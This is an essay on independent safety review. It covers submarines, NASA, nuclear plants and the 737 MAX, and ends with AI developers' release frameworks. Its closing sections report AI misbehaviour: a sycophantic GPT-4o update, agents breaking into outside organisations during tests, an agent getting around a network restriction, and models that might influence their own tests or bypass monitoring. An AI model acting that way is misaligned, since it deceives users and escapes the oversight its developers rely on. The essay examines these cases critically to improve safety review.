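Protection from punishment was decisive in aviation, where pilots distrusted a reporting system until it moved to an agency that could not punish them. But protection alone would not have been enough for the Starliner engineer, who stopped speaking up for fear of being ignored in the meeting, not of being fired. That engineer needed someone who was required to respond to the argument.

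A duty to answer also achieves little if the person answering is under pressure to launch. Several managers listened to the Challenger engineers for most of an evening and gave them a clear answer. The engineers would have had a better chance if they could have appealed to someone who was not responsible for the launch date, and if the appeal had delayed the launch until that person decided.

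## What makes a review independent

An appeal can bring in someone who is not responsible for the schedule, but only if somebody objects. An independent review includes such a person from the start, so the check happens even if everyone on the project agrees. In a fully independent review, the reviewers' pay, promotion, information and methods do not depend on the people whose work they judge. Organisations often call a review independent when it meets only part of this definition.

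### Four kinds of independence

Reviewers are independent in career and pay if the people they review cannot promote, dismiss or reward them. If a project's manager writes an engineer's yearly appraisal, the engineer has a reason to review the project leniently, and may do so without noticing.

Budget independence is separate from job security. A project manager who cannot fire a reviewer can still refuse to pay for a test if the reviewer's office relies on the project's money. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced this weakness at NASA to the 1960s. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA create separate safety offices, but these still depended on money from the programmes they oversaw. NASA set up a new safety office at headquarters after Challenger, but Congress's auditors found in 1990 that the safety offices at the field centres still got most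 of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and NASA had not fixed this when it lost Columbia.

Reviewers have independence of information when they can find out what is happening without relying on the project's own account. The Nimrod's independent adviser was a separate company, but this provided no safeguard because it signed off the safety case without reading the reports.

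Independence of method means using different tests, models or assumptions from the project's. A reviewer who repeats a calculation with the project's own model may catch an arithmetic error but will not catch a flaw in the model. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force, has its own laboratories and analysts, and its staff follow each rocket from design requirements to flight results. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that 2.9% of the launches the corporation checked had failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. However, the figures came from a briefing at the corporation's own forum, and commercial customers may have flown different rockets, so the checks may explain only part of the gap.

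Reviewers whose careers and budgets are separate from the project's have less motive to reach the conclusions its staff want. Separation may not remove that motive entirely, since agents paid a flat fee still favoured their clients in the company-valuation experiments. Independent access to information helps protect against structural secrecy, and independent methods can catch mistakes that everyone on a project makes in good faith. It is therefore worth asking which of these kinds of independence a reviewer has, including when the reviewer is an outside evaluator or auditor hired by an AI developer.

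### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of dangers. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss a given danger only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so adding the second reviewer would cut missed dangers by a factor of ten.

In practice, reviewers often attended the same universities, read the same test report and hold the same beliefs about the technology. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of dangers, and a fifth of those misses have a cause that affects both of them. Both then miss the same 2% of dangers for that shared reason (0.2 × 0.1). Each also misses another 8% independently, and those misses coincide for 0.64% of dangers (0.08²). In total, both reviewers miss about 2.6% of dangers, more than two and a half times the 1% expected if all their misses were independent. Nuclear engineers make the same correction when they estimate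 how often a pump and its back-up will fail together.

Here are the results for other amounts of overlap, assuming that a shared cause affects every reviewer:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two reviewers both miss | Three reviewers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If a fifth of misses have a common cause, hiring a third reviewer lowers the share of problems that every reviewer misses from 2.6% to 2.1%. Halving the overlap between the first two reviewers' misses instead lowers it to 1.8%. An organisation that already has two reviewers may therefore gain more from giving one of them a different test or a separate source of data than from hiring a third.

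Reviewers may also become less careful because they expect a colleague to catch whatever they miss. The political scientist Scott Sagan has warned that extra guards can make a dangerous facility less secure for this reason. If a fifth of each reviewer's misses are shared, two complacent reviewers who each miss 27% of dangers will together miss about as many as one careful reviewer who misses 10%. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said that extra layers of protection also make an organisation more complex, which can itself cause failures.

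These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true overlap for most safety reviews. Still, the calculation explains why inquiries keep finding that several groups approved the same mistake.

### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963, the American nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors had tested some of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints with a new ultrasonic technique, but only as many as they could without delaying the ship. Of the 145 joints they tested, 14% were below standard. At that rate, the whole submarine would have had more than 400 bad joints.

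*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress by a senior Navy engineer after the Columbia accident, gives the Navy's best guess about what happened next. At least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water caused short circuits that shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

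Less than two months later, the Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE. Its only purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and make sure the crew can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

SUBSAFE divides power between three groups. Programme managers must build and maintain the submarines on time and within budget. A technical authority sets the safety requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. A separate safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone's compliance. Before a submarine goes on sea trials, its programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official in front of representatives of the other two groups. Any of the three groups can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. Officials hold another review after the trials, before allowing unrestricted operations.

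In an independent review, the programme manager cannot relax a requirement to meet a deadline. A NASA team that studied SUBSAFE a few months before the Columbia accident found that programme managers had almost no power to trade safety requirements against cost or schedule (NASA, 2002). The team summed up the rule as "no certification, no submarine". NASA's shuttle programme, by contrast, had waivers for 3,233 parts whose failure could destroy the orbiter and its crew, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

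For each weld, test and repair, SUBSAFE's reviewers also require a record of what was done and measured, signed by the person who did it. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. If a record is missing, the work does not count, however skilled the worker was. Auditors check a sample of the records and the installed equipment on each submarine. They also audit the shipyards, the fleet and the Navy's own headquarters to see whether each can still do the work properly.

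Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, but had never lost one certified under SUBSAFE. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board, was not certified. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have dealt with. A later statement from NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme, gives the cause as unknown. If so, nobody can say whether certification would have helped.

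This record is weaker evidence than the comparison suggests. Thirteen of the 16 losses came before the end of the Second World War, in much cruder vessels. Between then and 1963, the Navy lost the Cochino after a battery explosion, the Stickleback in a collision, and the Thresher. Only the Thresher closely resembles the accidents that SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. If such accidents happened once in 18 years on average, there would still be an 11% chance (e^(−40/18)) of none in the 40 years before Sullivan spoke.

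The Navy's response to SUBSAFE's decline is better evidence. In the mid-1980s, after audits and equipment failures raised doubts about the quality of work, the Navy's chief engineer asked an experienced group to examine the whole programme. The group found that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat standards as goals, which is the kind of normalisation of deviance the programme was designed to prevent. The Navy had already moved the safety office into a separate organisation in 1985, more than 20 years after SUBSAFE began, and the review led it to insist on strict compliance again.

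SUBSAFE is much weaker against false records. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, admitted in 2021 that she had falsified strength and toughness tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. She had done so for about three decades, until a colleague noticed suspicious results in 2017. The Navy's auditors were independent of the foundry in their pay, careers and budget, but they relied on its test results. To catch the fraud, they would have needed to retest some of the steel themselves.

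### NASA's technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to adopt something like the Navy's division of power. It recommended an independent engineering authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could grant waivers. It would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," according to a report by the journalist Graham Warwick.

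NASA was slow to act on this. The Return to Flight Task Group (2004), which monitored NASA's response to the accident, noted in an interim report that the agency was still planning the new authority. In July 2005, Discovery made the first flight after the accident, and its fuel tank also shed a large piece of foam, which missed the shuttle.

Seven of the task group's 25 or so members published a separate opinion afterwards. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005), they warned that checking the board's recommendations one at a time could leave a misleading "impression of accomplishment". *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (Government Executive, 2005) reported their view that NASA had set unrealistic deadlines and then cut technical corners to meet them. One of the seven, William Wegner, had been deputy head of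 the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, so he could compare NASA's work with that programme's demanding standards.

NASA's first version of the authority gave "warrants" to individual experts. Some experts covered a system, such as the orbiter, and others covered an engineering discipline across the agency. A central fund paid for their work. They did not report to programme managers and had equal standing with them on questions of human safety. The experts relied on a network of "trusted agents" around NASA to collect and analyse data.

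Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, replaced this system the following year. He gave the authority to the existing engineering organisations at NASA's centres and to a chief engineer on each project. He also dropped the word "independent" from the name. He had a good argument for the change, since a chief engineer who attends a project's meetings every week knows more about it than a distant expert does. But the chief engineer may come to share the project team's assumptions and their wish to launch. Under Griffin's design, NASA took on some of that risk in exchange for better information.

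NASA kept several safeguards. According to its *Technical Authority FAQs*, a project's chief engineer is funded from outside the project, and a manager in the centre's engineering organisation signs the engineer's appraisal. Ordinary engineers whose salaries the project pays cannot hold technical authority. If the project wants to waive a technical standard, the technical authority's ruling is binding unless someone higher up overturns it.

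However, the authority normally cannot stop a project by objecting to its other decisions. The project manager may go ahead "at risk" while senior officials consider the dissent, provided those officials know beforehand that the project will proceed. Under SUBSAFE, an objection stops certification until it is resolved. NASA's rule avoids needless delays, but a project may be committed to a course of action before anyone decides whether the dissent was right.

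The second flight after Columbia, in July 2006, tested the new arrangement. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed the launch because foam might break off the small ramps that protected brackets on the fuel tank from ice. The programme wanted to fly, and NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch after hearing the dispute, partly because the astronauts could wait for rescue on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. In NASA's *From the Administrator* (2013), he wrote that the process had worked well in this case, because such a serious disagreement deserved top management's attention.

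He had a point, because during Columbia's last flight the engineers' doubts never reached senior managers in any detail, whereas Griffin knew exactly which risk he was accepting and who disagreed. The shuttle returned safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence that he was right. Griffin was also responsible for the shuttle's schedule, so the final decision lacked the independence that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had wanted for the review.

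NASA also created the Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. It brings together specialists from across the agency to examine urgent technical problems, and headquarters funds it. Its staff can run their own tests and analyses, which gives NASA some independence of method, but the center only advises projects and cannot ground them. The technical authorities who felt that Starliner's managers ignored them also had a separate chain of command, so NASA's more recent difficulties have had less to do with reviewers' place in the organization than with how much weight managers give their advice.

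### Review by peers

A partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 convinced American nuclear companies that one badly run reactor could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of that year, and every company that operated a commercial reactor joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

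About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch operators and maintenance crews at work, interview them and look for weaknesses. The host company does not decide these visitors' promotions, and the visitors know what a well-run control room looks like. They also see far more than a reviewer who reads a safety case at a desk.

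INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1 (the best) to 5. It does not publish the ratings, because companies might hide problems if they expected the press to report them. But other chief executives find out. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president went through the ratings in front of the heads of all the companies, which embarrassed those with the worst ratings. A bad rating also raises what a company pays to the industry's mutual insurer.

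This pressure did not always work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the regulator, the NRC, closed it in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a scathing assessment of their management. Within months, the president resigned and the chairman retired early. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator, because a company that ignored its peers knew the NRC could shut it down.

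American reactors have improved a great deal since INPO began. In 2010, its president, James Ellis, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill that a typical plant had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s and now usually had none. According to the US Energy Information Administration, reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. A plant that rarely breaks down gives its safety systems fewer emergencies to handle, although high output is not the same as safety.

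It is hard to know how much of this INPO achieved. All the companies joined at about the same time, so there are no American reactors without peer review to use as a comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Later, many states deregulated electricity, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and the consolidation of ownership had raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%. INPO probably still deserves some credit, since its teams worked directly on the problems that caused shutdowns.

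### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio when the nozzle moved. After clearing away the dried boric acid around it, they found a hole about the size of an American football. Acidic cooling water had leaked through the crack and eaten away about six inches (15 cm) of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. A later analysis for the NRC estimated that the lining might have burst after another two to 13 months of operation.

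Neither the NRC's inspectors nor INPO's visiting teams had found the hole, despite years of warning signs. Rust particles had clogged a radiation monitor's filters so badly that staff were changing them about every other day. A photograph from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits flowing from the lid.

The NRC and INPO had separate staff, budgets and career paths, and neither answered to the plant's owner, FirstEnergy. But like FirstEnergy and much of the industry, they assumed that boric acid on such a hot surface would dry into harmless crystals, so white deposits seemed like a cleaning problem. Both reviewers also relied on the company to inspect the lid and report accurately. FirstEnergy later paid $28 million and accepted responsibility for employees' false statements to the NRC about those inspections.

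A shared assumption and a shared source of information are the common causes in the two-reviewer calculation. A third organisation that believed dry boric acid was harmless and read the same reports would probably have missed the hole too, but a reviewer who insisted on seeing the bare metal would have found it.

The NRC also made an error of decision. In 2001, after finding cracked nozzles at similar plants, its staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a planned shutdown at the end of March 2002, and they agreed on mid-February. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced this decision. The burden of proof had also reversed, as it had at NASA. The Inspector General found that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of a problem before it would close a plant,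 although its own standard required reasonable assurance of safety.

### Delegated review on the 737 MAX

Some regulators let a company's employees check compliance on the regulator's behalf, an arrangement known as delegated review. The FAA has used it for decades. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people and led to much closer scrutiny of delegated review.

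In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing first designed it for rare situations, then gave it more power while making it depend on a single sensor. Boeing also badly wanted regulators to treat the MAX as a version of the existing 737, so that pilots would not need expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots did need that training.

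The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Under an older system, the FAA had chosen and supervised the representatives. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed these representatives, who checked the work of the company that paid them.

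In its September 2020 report on the MAX, the US House transportation committee found that Boeing staff had discussed in 2013 how to avoid presenting MCAS to the FAA as a new function, because calling it new might lead to more scrutiny and training. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed with the plan. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the FAA's representatives inside Boeing knew about this test, but the committee found no sign that any had told the FAA.

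The committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, in which 39% said they perceived undue pressure and 29% said they worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey cannot show how often pressure changed a decision. Because Boeing ran it, some employees may have been reluctant to answer candidly, and the true figures could be higher.

The FAA's own decisions were part of the failure, along with the delegation. As Barkett and colleagues note, congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns about certification. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. Even with that estimate, it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened less than five months after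 the first.

The practical case for delegation is also strong. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. The people who understand a new flight-control system best usually work for the company that designed it. An expert committee appointed by the Department of Transportation reviewed the process in January 2020 and supported keeping delegation, which it considered an effective part of a safety system with a very good record. Even under SUBSAFE, the Navy lets shipyards approve small departures from a standard within written limits.

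The reasons for using company experts would still apply if the company did not control their careers. The FAA could choose the representatives, speak to them directly and reserve review of the most novel features for its own engineers. Congress partly adopted this approach in December 2020, when it required the FAA to approve the people Boeing selects and prohibited the company from interfering with their work.

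An expert panel requested by Congress then spent about a year examining Boeing's arrangements. It read more than 4,000 pages of documents and interviewed more than 250 people before reporting in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had made it harder for managers to interfere with the representatives or retaliate against them. But managers could still put pressure on the representatives, because they could affect the representatives' salaries and position on the list for temporary lay-offs.

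### Features of the arrangements that held up

SUBSAFE and INPO have the best records of the arrangements described here, although each had serious failures and neither record proves that review was the cause. In both, the reviewers had some power over the people they reviewed. A submarine could not go to sea unless the technical authority and the safety office agreed. INPO could not close a plant, but a bad rating was expensive and embarrassing, and the NRC could act if a company ignored its peers.

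Reviewers in both systems also checked things firsthand. INPO's teams watched people work, and SUBSAFE's auditors inspected installed equipment. Both systems failed when reviewers accepted someone else's account of something they could have checked themselves, such as the strength of a submarine's steel or the condition of a reactor lid.

It also helped that the people trying to meet a deadline did not control the safety standard. SUBSAFE's requirements changed 37 times in the first 11 years, but a programme manager could not change them to get a particular submarine out of the yard. This separation is easier to maintain when a danger is as specific as flooding and successive designs are similar. NASA's team thought submarines differed from spacecraft in this respect, and that submarine crews had different opportunities to recover from a critical failure.

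Both systems relied on reviewers who understood the technology well enough to argue with its designers. That expertise is hard to maintain. Sullivan reported that the Navy had hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998 for a net gain of only 300, and he still worried that it would soon have too few to oversee its submarines properly. The FAA delegated work to Boeing largely because the agency lacked such people.

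Finally, the Navy checked the reviewers as well as the submarines. Its audits covered its own headquarters, and its senior review in the 1980s found that standards had declined before any certified submarine sank. Outsiders gave NASA similar warnings about its safety offices in 1990, 1999 and 2002, but they could only recommend changes, and NASA kept flying the shuttle without making them.

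## How AI developers review their own models

In the United States, no regulator certifies AI models before release the way the FAA certifies aircraft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models and decide whether to train them further, let employees use them or release them. Each has published a framework describing how it makes these decisions. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish and follow such a framework.

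### Who tests, advises and decides

OpenAI's staff run automated tests on each new frontier model and summarise the results in a "Capabilities Report". If a model reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability, they also write a "Safeguards Report", which covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. If it reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also publishes a safety report with each major launch. David Robinson oversaw 12 of these before he resigned in protest at the company's safety culture, according to the blog thezvi.

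The internal reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster", so Altman can decide without it. He also appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and controls the resources for carrying out the framework. The members' careers and budget therefore depend on him, and unlike the Navy's SUBSAFE office, which can stop a submarine, the group cannot stop a release.

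The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees Altman's decisions. It can demand reports from him, and the board can reverse his decisions. Altman was one of the committee's first members, according to OpenAI (2024). In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and it can delay a release.

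The committee gained a stronger position in October 2025, when OpenAI's nonprofit parent turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for the conversion. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), said the committee would have the right to control safety procedures and halt releases. Within a year, the committee's chair would no longer be allowed to sit on the corporation's own board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The corporation's directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important condition.

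These rules make the committee much more independent than the Safety Advisory Group, but it still gets much of its information from the leaders it oversees. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, later appointed Paul Christiano to the committee. He had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so he should be well placed to question what those leaders tell the committee.

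Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied until February 2026, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", Jared Kaplan, decided whether to go ahead with a model. Staff first wrote a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and asked for comments inside and outside the company. Before going ahead, Amodei and Kaplan had to send their decision and the reports to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors. Kaplan was also a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, so he understood the models well but had helped to build them.

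Google DeepMind's researchers run "early warning" tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Under the February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches such a level needs a safety case before general release, and an internal Google council must find the case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework assigns no role to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

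### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

On 17 August 2026, news outlets repeated a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this the next day. The updated version of Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had described a similar division of work, so the two sides mostly disagree about whether what remains is still a team. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) adds that Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, had recently left the company.

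In the first version of its framework, OpenAI asked one Preparedness team to run the tests, forecast risks and combine the findings in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. Constantin argues that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. That could be a problem because some risks combine. A model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might bypass the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. If one team studies hacking and another studies autonomy, each might find the risk it studies acceptable.

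Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could still put the findings together. The reorganisation makes structural secrecy more likely, but outsiders would have to see the reports to know whether important findings now get lost.

### Where judgement enters

OpenAI describes its most important thresholds in words rather than numbers. For example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological threat. The automated tests have numerical thresholds, but the Safety Advisory Group also uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a given level. Some discretion is sensible because a test can be faulty, but it also gives people who want a release more room to explain away a bad result.

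A dispute in February 2026 showed that whether safeguards are required can depend on a framework's wording. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Before a model at that level is used on a large scale inside the company, the framework requires safeguards in case the model pursues aims its developers did not intend (is "misaligned"). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods and that its wording had been ambiguous. The group replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release (Fortune, 2026).

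The group has the better argument about procedure. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk but not when it lists the required safeguards, so OpenAI's reading is possible but far from obvious. A company that decides what a rule means when it has a finished model to release is likely to prefer the reading that allows the release.

OpenAI has also become stricter about uncertainty. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, says the company has treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. This approach puts the burden of proof on those who think a model is below the threshold. The document also covers smaller disasters than the older framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier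 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments.

OpenAI was late in preparing for its models to reach the "Critical" level of its framework. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of them did, but it was still revising the framework in August 2026.

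In February 2026, Anthropic relied on the opinions of its own staff to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, because the model did too well on the automated tests for them to settle the question. According to the safety report published with the model, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees, and none thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. These employees knew the work well, but they belonged to the company that wanted to release the model, and the company-valuation experiments suggest that belonging to one side can bias an honest estimate.

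Anthropic disclosed in the same report that its engineers had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested the model, partly because they were short of time. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own results. A second test that relied on the same software would share this weakness.

All three companies have also said that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's earlier policy had a footnote similar to OpenAI's clause on relaxing safeguards after a rival's release. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves little if another has already released a model with the same dangers. But each company judges for itself whether this has happened, and would benefit commercially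 from concluding that it has.

### How binding is the framework?

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what the framework commits OpenAI to do. They distinguished clauses that demand an action from those that only request, encourage or allow it, and compared the framework with a list of 24 types of AI risk. They concluded that the framework requests tests for only a small minority of risks and demands no tests, encourages the release of models with a "Medium" capability for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to override every safety recommendation.

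The conclusion about the chief executive is the strongest because it follows directly from OpenAI's own rules, although the board can reverse his decision. The conclusion about "Medium" models is less convincing. OpenAI removed the label because it had never affected what the company did, and removing it permits the release of such models but does little to encourage it.

Coggins and colleagues also argue that the framework imposes no requirements because it is only a PDF file, but the same argument would apply to the SUBSAFE manual. A rule is binding when someone can stop or punish a breach, and California gained that power under SB 53 a few months after their paper appeared. The law still leaves developers a lot of freedom. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that a company can adopt any safety plan it chooses and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate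 the plan or lie about it.

One of the paper's criticisms was already out of date. The criticism, based on a May 2024 announcement, was that Altman helped lead the board's safety committee, but OpenAI had replaced that arrangement a year before the paper appeared.

### Learning or drift in policy revisions

Barkett and colleagues propose a test for whether a developer that changes its policy is learning or normalising deviance. A learning developer's revisions should follow new safety information and make the thresholds more precise or stricter. If the developer is normalising deviance, its revisions should instead follow competitive events, make the policy more permissive and entrench competitor clauses. Barkett and colleagues call the test partial and leave it to others to apply.

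In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements by itself. It promised to publish regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

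OpenAI presented its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework as a simplification, with two clear thresholds instead of four levels. The company wrote that stronger models would need more planning, that it was releasing models more often, and that it had learned from a year of using such frameworks. It also shifted priority from safety drills to continuous attempts to break its safeguards.

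The most important changes in the two revisions fit different explanations:

| Change | Company's reason | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | A lone pause would let less careful rivals set the pace | Competition |
| Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports | Single thresholds were often hard to judge | Learning |
| OpenAI assesses each safeguard separately | Its old method, retesting the safeguarded model, was flawed | Learning |
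| OpenAI relies more on automated tests | It releases models more often | Competition |
| OpenAI may relax safeguards after a rival's release | The rival would already have raised the risk | Competition |

Both companies seem to have been learning while also responding to competition. The clearest warning sign is that Anthropic dropped its pledge, which made the policy more permissive and moved competitors from a footnote to the centre of the decision. Anthropic's argument is also troubling because, if every developer accepts it, none will pause, however dangerous the models become, unless governments or an agreement between companies make them all pause together.

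But the change does not look much like the gradual drift Diane Vaughan described at NASA. Anthropic announced that it was lowering a standard and defended the decision in public. The test cannot distinguish an open change of strategy from unnoticed drift, because both would follow competitive events.

Timing alone is also weak evidence. Suppose rivals release important models at random, once every two weeks on average. The chance that at least one release falls in the 30 days before any given date is about 88% (1 − e^(−30/14)), so most policy revisions would follow a release even if the two were unrelated. Researchers would need to compare many revisions with that background rate and look at what changed and why. Two revisions can illustrate this test, but they are too few to establish a trend.

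### The GPT-4o release

OpenAI's most detailed public account of overruling its own testers concerns an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. None of the framework's categories covered such harm, so the decision to release the update depended on OpenAI's ordinary pre-release checks.

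OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage, although employees had been discussing the risk for some time. The company later wrote that it had to choose between the positive results and the testers' impressions, and that launching was the wrong call.

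The positive results were weaker evidence than they seemed. In training the update, OpenAI had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had made the model more flattering. It then checked the update partly by seeing whether users liked it. People tend to like flattery, so the fault that the trial needed to catch could easily have improved its results. Only the testers had a largely independent method, and OpenAI gave their doubts less weight because the testers had no numbers to support them. Roger Boisjoly's doubts carried less weight for the same reason the night before the Challenger launch.

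OpenAI had the relevant doubts but misjudged them. Its account doesn't describe anyone hiding a warning or keeping quiet, so structural secrecy and groupthink don't explain the case well. Readers cannot tell from the account whether people misjudged the doubts because they wanted to launch or because they trusted the measurements. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems in a model as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

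### Decisions to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work for safety reasons in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it postponed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's models also broke into three organisations during tests. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

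In September an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that this was the company's second training pause in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to restart.

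On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions show that leaders at both companies were willing to accept delays despite intense competition. The training pauses are weaker evidence that the reviews worked, because they came after agents had already escaped their restrictions. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is better evidence, because OpenAI found the problem in tests and acted before the public could use the model.

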